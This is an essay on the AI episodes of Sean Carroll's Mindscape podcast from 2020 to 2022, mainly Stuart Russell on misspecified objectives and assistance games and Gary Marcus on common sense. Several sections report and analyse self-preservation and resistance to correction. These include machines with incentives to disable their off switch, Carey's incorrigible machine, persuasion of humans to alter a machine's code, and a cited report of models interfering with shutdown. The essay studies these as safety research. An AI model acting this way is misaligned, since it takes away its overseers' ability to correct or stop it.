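# Sean Carroll's Mindscape podcast on AI, robots and minds, 2020 to 2022

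## The podcast and its AI episodes before ChatGPT

The American physicist Sean Carroll has hosted the weekly interview podcast *Mindscape* since July 2018. Its subjects run from cosmology to cooking, and artificial intelligence (AI) is a minor one. Between January 2020 and 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, Carroll published two long conversations devoted to AI, one with the computer scientist Stuart Russell about machines that pursue the wrong goals and one with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus about why machines lacked common sense. Other guests in those years discussed automation, consciousness and the dangers of the far future, and AI came up as a side topic.

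Carroll works on cosmology and the foundations of quantum mechanics. He was at the California Institute of Technology until 2022, when he moved to Johns Hopkins University to teach both physics and philosophy. Carroll (2020) told the philosopher Daniel Dennett that he calls his position "poetic naturalism", the view that there is only the natural world but there are many ways of talking about it. On this view, talk of baseballs or persons can capture something real even though fundamental physics mentions neither. He therefore cannot appeal to a soul when he asks whether a machine could have a mind. He is a well-read outsider to AI who owned the standard textbook, by Russell and Peter Norvig, and described himself as "not really an AI person".

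The show grew out of the interviews Carroll did for his book *The Big Picture* (2016). In Physics Today's *Author Q&A* (2019), he said he had enjoyed questioning philosophers and other experts about their ideas, and that a podcast gave him an excuse to keep doing it. He wants at least one big idea in every episode and looks for guests who like to talk at length. Authors with a new book often volunteer, but he usually turns them down. A regular episode comes out on a Monday and normally has one guest, who talks with Carroll for one to two hours. This gives the guest time to go through an argument step by step, but with no rival expert present, any objection has to come from Carroll.

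Carroll opens each conversation with a solo introduction, and these introductions show when the episodes were recorded. He began *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* (April 2020) with the COVID-19 lockdown. He hoped that listeners were staying home and safe, and said that he had it easier than most because he already worked from home. He then remarked how much worse a quarantine would have been before computers and the internet, which led into the day's subject. He also explained that he would not turn the show over to epidemiology because plenty of people knew more about it than he did, though he had already released one special episode on the coronavirus, with the epidemiologist Tara Smith, on 18 March. Five weeks after the Russell episode, in *Scott Aaronson on Complexity, Computation, and Quantum Gravity*, he was still wishing his audience health and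 sanity in a "weird situation".

Once a month, Carroll answers as many questions as he can from listeners who support the show through the payment site Patreon, at a dollar or two per episode. In the spring of 2020 these supporters voted to let everyone hear the answers, and in the May "Ask Me Anything" recording, *AMA*, Carroll (2020) said he was putting the audio on YouTube for the time being. In November the recordings began appearing in the main feed, without episode numbers. The November *AMA* (Carroll, 2020) included a transcript and the list of questions. Most of the questions were about physics, but one supporter asked for his opinion of integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness, and another asked whether he would move his own consciousness into an android to live indefinitely.

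### Which episodes dealt with AI

The table lists the regular episodes from this period whose guest or advertised subject is clearly connected with AI, robots or machine minds. The last column is based on Carroll's titles.

| Date | No. | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2020 | 78 | Daniel Dennett, philosopher | Minds, patterns and the scientific image |
| 2 March 2020 | 86 | Martin Rees, astronomer | Threats to humanity, posthumanity, life in the universe |
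| 27 April 2020 | 94 | Stuart Russell, computer scientist | Making AI compatible with humans |
| 18 May 2020 | 97 | John Danaher, philosopher | An automated utopia |
| 10 August 2020 | 109 | Jason Torchinsky, motoring writer | Self-driving cars |
| 24 August 2020 | 111 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Anthropic selection and living in a simulation |
| 19 July 2021 | 156 | Catherine D'Ignazio, data researcher | Data, objectivity and bias |
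| 11 October 2021 | 168 | Anil Seth, neuroscientist | Emergence, information and consciousness |
| 14 February 2022 | 184 | Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | AI and common sense |
| 28 February 2022 | 186 | Sherry Turkle, sociologist | How technology affects our humanity |
| 7 March 2022 | 187 | Andrew Leigh, economist and politician | The politics of looming disasters |
| 9 May 2022 | 196 | Judea Pearl, computer scientist | Cause and effect |
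| 15 August 2022 | 207 | William MacAskill, philosopher | Doing good in the present and future |

*Podcast Archives* lists the last regular episode before ChatGPT as number 219, so the period has 142 regular episodes. The thirteen in the table make up only about 9 percent of them, and only Russell's and Marcus's have "Artificial Intelligence" in the title. The episodes a week before and a week after Russell's were about bears and truth, respectively.

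Even 9 percent is an overestimate, because several of these guests came mainly to discuss something else. Rees had helped to found the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and CSER's announcement, *Martin Rees on Sean Carroll podcast* (2020), lists runaway AI as a threat alongside nuclear war and artificial pandemics. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to make AI risk a public topic, but in *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation* Carroll introduced him as a driving force behind the simulation argument, which concerns the chance that our world is a computer program. The episode's other advertised topic was the "Doomsday Argument", an attempt to estimate how long civilisation will last from how early in its history we find ourselves. Leigh and MacAskill had each just written a book that treats AI as one danger among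 several. Danaher was the optimist of the group. In *John Danaher on Our Coming Automated Utopia*, Carroll credits him with the view that machines may soon make work optional, and that this would be very good.

The episodes also come in clumps. Rees, Russell and Danaher appeared within eleven weeks of one another (Carroll, 2020, *Sean Carroll's Mindscape*). Almost eleven months passed between Bostrom's episode and that of D'Ignazio, the first relevant guest of 2021 (Carroll, *Podcast Archives*). Marcus, Turkle and Leigh appeared within three weeks in 2022 (*Podcast Archives*). No episode title in the period mentions a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT.

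Carroll spoke with two guests important to the questions about minds and robots before 2020, the philosopher David Chalmers and the robot ethicist Kate Darling. *Podcast Archives* dates the Chalmers episode, number 25, to 3 December 2018, and Carroll published the Darling episode, number 46, on 13 May 2019. Both came out before the books that readers now associate with these guests, Darling's *The New Breed* (2021) and Chalmers's *Reality+* (2022). Neither guest returned between January 2020 and the release of ChatGPT; *Podcast Archives* lists no episode with either in the winter of 2020 or the spring of 2021, just before Darling's book came out. Carroll had also spoken before 2020 with Derek Leben about ethics for robots and with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. In *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*, he set out the puzzle he would later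 put to Marcus, that computers do some things far better than any human but fail at things that are obvious to a small child.

### What AI could do in those years

Carroll's written introduction to the Russell episode names two AI achievements, playing Go and recognising pictures of dogs. Go is a board game with simple rules and far more possible positions than any computer could examine. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Researchers measured progress in image recognition with a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories, many of them dog breeds. In 2012 the winning program cut the error rate from about 26 percent to about 15, and within three years the best programs made fewer mistakes than a human who had practised the task.

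From the start, there was a question of how far such feats extended beyond their own domain. Carroll pointed out to Russell that Go has explicit rules and a finite number of positions, unlike driving a car or writing a poem. Russell agreed and added that AlphaGo could look ahead perhaps 50 moves, but if each move were a command from a brain to a muscle, 50 of them would cover about a tenth of a second. People plan years ahead because they think in large steps, such as taking a degree or writing a chapter, and fill in the small ones as they go.

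Opinions differed on self-driving cars. Russell called driving unsolved in April 2020. In August, Carroll (2020), in *Sean Carroll's Mindscape*, described self-driving cars as an enormous challenge but "plausibly on the way to being solved". According to the same listing's entry for the writer Maria Konnikova, computers were the best players of chess and Go, but humans were still the best at poker. The poker claim was already doubtful, because a program named Pluribus had beaten elite professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019.

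Russell explained why AI always seems to have achieved so little by citing an old saying in the field, that people stop calling something AI as soon as it works. His examples were speech recognition and the route-finding on a phone, which relies on methods from the late 1960s and early 1970s.

Route-finding belongs to *symbolic AI*, the older of the two main traditions. A symbolic program works with explicit symbols, variables and rules. For a journey, the symbols stand for junctions and roads, and each road has a length or an expected delay. The program extends the most promising partial routes until it can show that no other route is shorter. Rules can also be general, such as "if X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z". This rule applies even to people who are new to the program, and a programmer can read and correct it. But somebody has to write the rules,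 and nobody has managed to write one that defines a picture of a dog in terms of coloured dots.

*Deep learning* gets round this by leaving the rules out. The program is a network of simple units in many layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. The first layer takes in pixels, and the last produces a score for each category. At first the weights are random, and so are the answers. In training, the computer compares each answer with the correct label, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error and *η* a small step size. After millions of examples the network sorts new photographs well, but its skill is spread over millions of weights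 that no one can read as rules.

Dennett and Carroll had discussed the weakness of this method in the first episode of 2020. Dennett defines a pattern as anything in the data that lets you predict the next bit better than a coin flip would, and he tests whether a pattern is real by asking whether you could make money betting on it. Carroll asked whether AI lacked common sense because its networks were worse than people at finding patterns. Dennett partly agreed, but said that a deep-learning system will find patterns where there are none if you run it long enough. Some of the patterns it extracts from brain scans do predict what a person will do ten seconds later, but many of the others predict nothing. Engineers call this overfitting, and guard against it by testing a network on data they kept out of its training. Carroll then suggested that networks can get by with being less clever than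 people because they handle so much more data. Dennett accepted this too, but added that people's quickness comes with a tendency to see patterns that are not there.

The two traditions can be combined. AlphaGo was a *hybrid system* in which neural networks proposed likely moves and estimated who was winning, while a conventional search worked through the possible continuations. In *Gary Marcus on Artificial Intelligence and Common Sense*, Carroll presents Marcus as an advocate of this general kind of combination.

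A *language model* is deep learning applied to text, and it fits Dennett's definition of a pattern-finder almost word for word. The program cuts text into pieces that are words or parts of words, and the network assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. Training raises *p*, the probability assigned to the piece that did come next, by making the average penalty −log *p* as small as possible. If the network assigned that piece a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.7; if it assigned one in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. To write, the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. Nobody supplies grammar or facts separately. The network acquires whatever grammar and facts it has because they help with prediction.

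The best-known language model of the period was GPT-3, which OpenAI presented at the end of May 2020, a month after Carroll's conversation with Russell. It had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, and its training text came mostly from the web. Users could now set a model a task by giving it examples. If they typed a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, GPT-3 would usually continue with the French. It wrote passable news stories and simple computer code, and it stated falsehoods as fluently as facts. ChatGPT was a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

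Opinion on GPT-3 was divided early on. Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021) is an interview with Marcus from three months before his *Mindscape* episode. The host, Anja Kaspersen, observed that people had hailed the model as a great achievement, then called its output "nothing but approximations without any real understanding". Marcus advised the field to stop giving such models all of its attention.

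## Stuart Russell on machines given the wrong goals

Stuart Russell teaches computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he co-founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. He came on the podcast to discuss his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that AI researchers have built on a faulty design from the start, and that the fault matters more as the machines get better.

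Carroll first asked Russell what "artificial intelligence" means. Russell said that in practice it has meant building systems that take an objective from people and find ways to achieve it. The objective may be a goal, such as winning at Go, or a reward to maximize, such as profit on the stock market. Russell calls this the *standard model* of AI. Even a thermostat fits it, and he sees a continuum from thermostats up to humans and beyond, depending on how complicated the objective and the surroundings are.

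### Why a better optimiser can do more harm

Carroll wondered whether all intelligence amounts to maximising something. Russell answered with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It starts from a few rules that rational preferences should obey. One is transitivity: if you prefer sausage pizza to plain, and plain to pineapple, you should prefer sausage to pineapple. If your preferences instead run in a circle, you might prefer sausage to plain, pineapple to sausage, and plain to pineapple. Starting with a plain pizza, you would pay a little to swap it for sausage, pay again to swap that for pineapple, and pay a third time to get back the plain pizza you started with.

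The theorem states that anyone who obeys all the rules chooses as if maximising expected utility. Each possible outcome *o* has a number *u*(*o*), higher for outcomes the chooser likes better, and the chooser picks the action with the largest sum Σ *p*(*o*) · *u*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is the probability of the outcome given that action. The chooser need not actually calculate this sum. Your eyelid shuts when a finger comes at your eye, which is also the best action by a full calculation, but your brain doesn't do that calculation. In many real problems nobody could, because finding the best option would take a computer until the end of the universe. So Russell expects neither people nor machines to be fully rational, but he is interested in how much closer machines will get.

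The theorem does not guarantee that *u* is a good thing to maximise. A machine can pursue a terrible goal with perfect consistency, and people are bad at writing down what they want. A passenger who says "take me to the airport" does not mean no matter what. A human driver understands without being told that, if an earthquake brings down the Bay Bridge, the passenger does not want a 200-mile detour that arrives an hour after the flight has left.

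Russell's oldest example is King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched turn to gold, including his food and his family. His modern one is a machine whose only objective is to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. Human activity produces the carbon dioxide, and the machine has no reason to spare anything its objective leaves out, so the simplest solution is to get rid of humans. If its designers add a rule against killing, the machine can run a social media campaign for decades to persuade people that having children is immoral. Each correction closes one route but leaves others open, and a strong optimiser will find them even if a weak one might never do so.

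Russell argued that an off switch is not a reliable safeguard, although he noted that the law requires a big red one on every robot above a certain size. A machine that has been switched off will not achieve its objective, so a capable planner will act early to prevent that, even without a survival instinct. As he put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". People could no more rely on the switch than a player losing to AlphaGo could rely on recovering with a better move.

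### A machine that does not know what people want

Russell's remedy is to build machines whose only objective is to bring about the future that people prefer, but which do not know what people prefer. Human behaviour, including a cry of "stop", is then evidence about the objective, whereas under the standard model it is just noise. The mathematical version is the *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Russell's group had solved such games "in tiny little worlds", simulated grids with a simulated human and robot. In the solutions, the human taught the robot, sometimes by showing it a pit to avoid, and the robot asked permission before acting.

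*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models the shutdown of a machine. The machine can act at once, bypassing human control; switch itself off; or propose the action and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off.

An example with invented numbers shows why waiting can be the better choice. Suppose the machine estimates that an action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20.

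- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, provided the person judges correctly, because she will allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad.

Deferring is therefore worth 6 more than the next best option, although nobody has programmed the machine to obey. The gain comes entirely from what the person knows and the machine does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad.

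Both conditions matter. Let the person make the wrong call with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 14*e*, which falls to zero when *e* reaches about 43 percent. The more confident the machine, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate:

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
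|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

From the second row on, the machine's best alternative to deferring is to act without permission. A machine that is certain gains nothing by asking, and the slightest chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off when they model people as making mistakes mainly when little is at stake. They also don't think a machine should always defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a machine that is too uncertain will ask so often that it is of little use.

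### Carroll's questions and Carey's objection

Carroll liked the idea of building in uncertainty but asked whether these systems would "grow old and crotchety" and lose it as they gathered evidence. Russell thought that in practice they would never learn enough to become certain of what people want. No book on human needs records what colour people would like the sky to be, for example, because nobody has ever changed it. People are also uncertain about their own preferences. Russell had never smelt a durian, a fruit that some people adore and others cannot bear to have on the same aeroplane, so he did not know how he would react. Even if a machine did become certain, that need not be a disaster, because a machine that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability approaches certainty only when it is right. It would then resemble P. G. Wodehouse's butler Jeeves, who knows what his master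 wants before his master does.

Russell added the condition that the machine's initial beliefs must leave room for every preference people might have, which he admitted was "a tall order". Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already shown what can happen when this condition fails. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games; a machine is *incorrigible* if it resists correction.) In his example, the machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. The two cases are equally likely, and only the person knows which holds. In one game out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the machine read the −50 as +54.

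The faulty machine rates the risky option above the safe one whatever the person wants, so nothing she tells it will change its choice. An order to shut down also fails, because the machine rates the risky option above being off, which is worth 0. Disaster happens in 5 percent of games, with an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person could ever win.

Carey then tries some fixes. Hard-wiring the machine to obey a shutdown order works until the machine finds a way to avoid situations where the order can reach it. A large reward for shutting down makes machines that work correctly shut down too. A reward that exactly makes up for what the machine loses by shutting down is fragile, because any small benefit from avoiding the button is enough to make the machine avoid it.

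I find this the most damaging objection to the off-switch result, because people want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong, and the theorem assumes that nothing has. Carey wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the program is full of mistakes. He does not reject the framework, and he thinks an assistance game could accommodate such a module.

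A machine can also go wrong by misreading the person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes out of blocks. The robot assumes that the person places each block as if working alone, without trying to signal anything. If it starts more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, no move the person can make will stop it from building that shape. The robot does better when it reads each move as a deliberate hint.

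Carroll then asked whether human preferences are coherent enough to learn. Russell replied that experiments suggest people rank outcomes fairly consistently, but that they follow economists' other rules less closely. He cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people judge a remembered experience largely by its most intense moment and its end, not by adding up all the moments. Russell suggested that this might even be rational, since a bad memory can hurt for life. If someone's preferences are circular, no machine can satisfy them, though it can still learn that the person would rather have some pizza than starve.

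Changes in people's preferences over time worried Russell more. A person may want one thing for tomorrow now and another when tomorrow comes, and he asked which of those two selves the machine should serve. He also asked what would stop it from altering people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He had no solution, and said the gap between the tidy model and actual humans was probably the hardest part of his programme conceptually.

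Asked whether the machine could instead rewrite its own motives, Russell answered that computer scientists can already prove that certain programs meet a specification, even some programs that learn. One could hope to prove that a system will keep its basic design however much its parts improve. But a proof that the software never overwrites itself would not be enough, because the machine might talk a human into changing it. He compared this to spies who get around a provably secure system by bouncing a laser off an office window to pick up the sound of typing. Engineers would also have to prevent such persuasion, which he said would be much harder to guarantee.

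Carroll kept asking how the harm would come about physically. Russell thought it was more likely to come from a system spread over much of the world's cloud computing than from a single robot. He thought such a system would not need arms or legs, since Hitler had changed the world mostly with words. He also mentioned the "flash crash", in which trading programs interacted in unforeseen ways and wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in some 20 minutes. When Carroll asked for a more vivid picture, Russell said that anyone who hears a particular scenario will propose a rule against it, and then something different will happen. Chimpanzees could not have predicted in detail what humans would do to them either. This is a fair reason not to demand a detailed scenario, but it does not help anyone estimate how likely the harm is.

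### Would an intelligent machine know better?

Carroll objected that a system which blindly pursues its objective hardly deserves to be called superintelligent. Russell thought that people who reason this way are anthropomorphising. He said that the psychologist Steven Pinker and Melanie Mitchell, an earlier guest on the podcast, assert that a sufficiently intelligent entity will naturally act for the benefit of humans. Russell asked why it would benefit humans rather than Antarctic krill, which are far more numerous.

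In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, Mitchell (2019) objects to Russell's carbon dioxide example because the machine in it is brilliant at everything except common sense. She thinks emotions, desires and social judgment cannot easily be separated from the rest of human intelligence. She argues that a generally intelligent machine would develop its objectives by living in human society and culture, and that its common sense and values would temper how it pursued them. She writes that she cannot prove this. The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI* reports that she has since criticised newspaper warnings about superintelligence for lacking scientific evidence.

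So Mitchell does not claim that intelligence brings benevolence in general, and the krill example does not really address her point. A better reply for Russell would be that the carbon dioxide machine could know what people meant and still pursue its objective, just as a person can understand a moral code without caring about it. Russell and Mitchell ultimately disagree about whether the ability to plan can develop without the values that accompany it in humans. Neither has shown that it can or cannot, but Russell's case for precautions requires only that it be possible.

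### When it might happen

Russell did not think superintelligence was imminent. He thought human-level AI still needed about half a dozen major breakthroughs. One was getting machines to invent the large steps in which people plan, instead of relying on a programmer to supply them. He also thought machines lacked common sense. Most researchers expected human-level AI around the middle of the century, but Russell called himself more conservative and expected it nearer the end.

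Russell did not think researchers should put off work on the control problem just because the danger might be decades away. If astronomers found an asteroid likely to hit the Earth in 60 or 70 years, he argued, we would start work now. He also thought that the much simpler algorithms that choose what billions of people see on social media were already doing serious damage. If researchers solved the control problem, he believed, AI could give everyone on Earth the living standard of well-off people in the West, which he estimated would be worth about 13,500 trillion dollars. He thought a machine that understood our preferences would refuse to keep tying our shoelaces for ever, because we do not want to become helpless.

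Two guests returned to the subject in 2022. The Australian politician Andrew Leigh told *Mindscape* in March that unchecked AI was the catastrophic risk that worried him most, although he had not been thinking about it when he entered parliament in 2010. He cited a survey in which researchers' median guess for when machines would overtake humans was 2061. He described the danger much as Russell had, but his example was a machine that turns our buildings and cars into paper clips, while Russell's involved carbon dioxide. Leigh wanted machines to be "observant, humble and altruistic", and feared that a race between the great powers would leave no time for such care.

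Carroll asked why we could not just unplug the machine. Leigh described a program that learned to play Tetris, which nobody can win, and paused the game for good just before losing. Carroll loved the example but was not persuaded. He said that evolution gave animals intelligence and a drive for self-preservation together, and that a designed machine might have the first without the second. Leigh could not imagine a machine that had any substantial desire and did not mind being switched off. Both were partly right. As Russell had told Carroll two years before, a fixed objective is enough to make a machine resist being switched off, even without a survival instinct. But the off-switch game describes a machine that has an objective and still has an incentive to leave its off switch alone.

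The philosopher William MacAskill discussed AI only briefly in August, in Mindscape's *William MacAskill on Maximizing Good in the Present and Future*. He worried about "value lock-in", in which bad values take control and stay there indefinitely. This could happen, for example, if a mistake in AI development left machines in charge, pursuing some worthless goal. He wanted society to prepare before human-level AI arrives, because we cannot learn by trial and error as we did with plane crashes. His main example of an existential risk, however, was an engineered pandemic. Leigh, now an assistant minister, has continued to discuss such risks. Michael West Media's *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans* (2026) reports that he names rogue AI and an engineered pandemic as the most likely ways for humanity to die out within a century.

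### Assistance games since the episode

Russell has since campaigned for limits on AI development. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for laboratories to pause training the largest models for six months. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

Russell has continued to work on assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, applies them to a much larger problem than the tiny worlds of 2020. Earlier studies seldom allowed for more than about ten possible goals. In this one, an assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10<sup>400</sup>. A standard learning method failed because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong,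 so it learned to build almost nothing. The successful program learns to predict the plan and the person's next move, then searches through possible actions as AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, does.

With a simulated partner, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the partner's work from 245 actions to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that expert. When the original assistant built a wall too high and the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that simulated humans who play almost perfectly predict real people's behaviour poorly, which supports Carroll's doubts about the idealised human in the theory.

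The experiment tested whether such an assistant is useful, not whether it would accept being switched off. The paper also sketches, but does not carry out, a way to train chatbots like this instead of by the usual method of rewarding answers that human raters like, which can teach a model to fool the raters. Most assistance games still can't be solved exactly, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac get around this only for a special class in which one well-chosen human action reveals the goal.

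Theorists have returned to the off-switch problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game, in which the person sends a shutdown command along with information about her preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences would not be indifferent between obeying a shutdown request and evading it, even if what followed were the same either way. But in tests described by *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), some of today's frontier models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task.

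## Gary Marcus on common sense and understanding

Russell had listed common sense among several things machines still lacked, and Gary Marcus considered it the main one. Marcus studied how children learn language before he turned to AI. He taught psychology at New York University and later founded two companies, Geometric Intelligence and Robust.AI. He told Carroll in February 2022 that he loves AI and does not think human-level machines are impossible. But he complained that the field had staked nearly everything on deep learning, which he reckoned was getting 99.9 percent of the investment.

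### Correlations without a model of the world

Marcus described deep learning to Carroll as a way of doing statistics on very large amounts of data. It works well when new cases resemble old ones, as in labelling photographs or recognising speech. It lacks a *world model*, an internal account of what things exist, how they relate to one another and what they can do. Looking at Carroll's room over a video link, Marcus could tell that the paper on top of the books would stay there. A vision system had recently labelled a fire truck overturned on a snowy road, with great confidence, as a snowplough, which is a common vehicle on such roads. In his earlier interview with the Carnegie Council, Marcus explained that people check what they see against what they know. If you seem to see a car hanging in the air, you put it down to noise, because you know cars don't float.

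Marcus thought machines had made some progress in vision but essentially none in understanding language. He considered GPT-3 a very good version of autocomplete. In his favourite example, you are thirsty and short of grape juice, so you find some cranberry juice, sniff it and pour it into the glass. GPT-3 continued the story by having you drink it and die. Marcus thought it did this because words about sniffing and thirst often come before a death in the text it learned from. In his view, the program had no knowledge of juice or poison.

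The example is weaker than it sounds. The full prompt, which Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published in 2020, also mentions that you have a bad cold and can't smell anything. A reader of detective stories might expect poison too, and GPT-3's task was to continue a text, not to give advice about drinks. The death shows that GPT-3 did not treat the passage as a question about juice, but it might still have answered such a question correctly.

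Carroll compared deep learning to the history of physics. Tycho Brahe collected observations of the planets, Kepler found rules that fitted them, and Newton explained why Kepler's rules held, which let physicists predict things far outside Brahe's data. Carroll suggested that deep learning had perhaps made us too good at doing what Brahe and Kepler did. Marcus replied that even a machine that could do what Kepler did would be progress, because programs for scientific discovery mostly choose among kinds of law that their designers supply, and Kepler had to come up with his own. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested something close to Carroll's comparison. They trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the forces between the bodies. The law implied by its answers was not Newton's, and it changed from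 one sample of solar systems to the next.

### Why a network fails to copy a number

Since 1998, Marcus has used a small example in which a network has to return five-digit binary numbers unchanged. Every number in its training ends in 0, such as 00110, 01100 and 10010. When the network is then given 10011, it answers 10010, while a person answers 10011.

The reason lies in how such a network learns. It has five inputs and five output units, one for each digit. Each output unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and squashes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. After each example, training changes each weight by

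−*η* × (output − correct digit) × input,

where *η* is again the step size. The correct digit for the fifth output unit is always 0, so training pushes the unit's sum down until it answers 0 to everything. The one weight that ought to grow is the weight from the fifth input. But that input is 0 in every example, so the change is always zero, and the weight keeps its random starting value. Suppose this value is 0.1 and the rest of the sum has sunk to −5. When 10011 arrives, the unit's sum is −4.9, which the squashing function 1/(1 + *e*<sup>4.9</sup>) turns into about 0.007. The network reads that as 0. The other four units have learned to copy, but each has its own weights, so the fifth cannot benefit from what they learned.

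Carroll pointed out that the network had not made a mistake in any simple sense, because "copy the first four digits and write 0" is a valid rule for the training data. It gives the same output as copying all five digits for the 16 five-digit binary numbers that end in 0, and a different output for the other 16, so more even numbers could not settle which rule is right. Marcus was delighted, and said that in 30 years nobody had asked him about this. He agreed that more than one rule always fits the data, so any learner's choice is a bet. People choose a rule that covers a whole class of cases, while this kind of network learns each output separately.

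A designer can change the network's built-in assumption. If all five output units share one set of weights, what they learn from the first four digits also applies to the fifth. The transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, shares its weights across positions in a text, which helps language models copy strings they have never seen. So the example proves that a learner needs some built-in assumption, but not that a deep network can't have the right one.

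Marcus believes humans have the right one very early. In an experiment that he and three colleagues published in *Science* in 1999, seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to "sentences" of three syllables. Some infants heard only the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga", and others only ABB, as in "ga ti ti". The researchers then played sentences made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and timed how long each infant looked towards a flashing light beside the loudspeaker. Infants looked for an average of 9.0 seconds when the pattern was new and 6.3 seconds when it was familiar. Fifteen of the 16 looked longer for the new pattern.

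Every test syllable was new, so the infants could not have relied on which syllable usually follows which. A second experiment ruled out cues from similar speech sounds, and 15 of 16 infants again told the patterns apart. A third compared AAB with ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition, and all 16 infants told them apart. Marcus concluded that infants represent something like algebraic variables. Other researchers soon built neural networks that reproduced the result, but some of these had first been trained on what counts as "same" and "different", which is roughly the ability in dispute.

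### The case for hybrid systems

Marcus objected when people called him "that symbolic guy". He wanted hybrid systems, and argued that several famous successes of deep learning already were hybrids. AlphaGo would have been much weaker without its search through possible moves. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shape of a protein, depended on a careful representation of three-dimensional geometry. Its 2020 version treated each building block of the protein as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation, so the network did not have to learn from examples that a rotated protein is still the same protein. OpenAI announced that a neural network had solved Rubik's cube with a robot hand, but the network controlled the fingers while a conventional symbolic algorithm chose which face to turn.

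The evidence since then is mixed. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, dropped the rigid pieces, predicted the positions of atoms directly, and was more accurate on many tasks. Carroll had raised the same problem with Go, where programs improved once their designers stopped teaching them human tricks. Marcus agreed about Go "at this moment", but thought it reflected ignorance about how to give a machine expert knowledge. For example, nobody could simply give a deep-learning system the California driving code.

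The most determined attempt to write common sense down was Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat had by then led for some 35 years. Cyc stores everyday knowledge as logical statements, and it could work out what Juliet expects to happen when she drinks the potion that will make her seem dead. Marcus thought GPT-3 could not make this kind of inference about juice. But people had to translate Shakespeare's play into logic for Cyc first, and Marcus admitted that a sceptic would say this left out the whole problem. He hoped that a system could learn to do this translation, but he did not think GPT-3 was the right one, because a programmer had no way to query it for which people its text referred to or what had been stated about them.

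### Pearl's three levels

Three months later Carroll put Marcus's argument to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who had his own version of it, based on the kinds of question a machine can answer. In Mindscape's *Judea Pearl on Cause and Effect*, Pearl distinguishes three levels. *Association* means inferring one thing from seeing another, *intervention* means predicting what will happen if you act, and *counterfactuals* concern what would have happened if something had been different.

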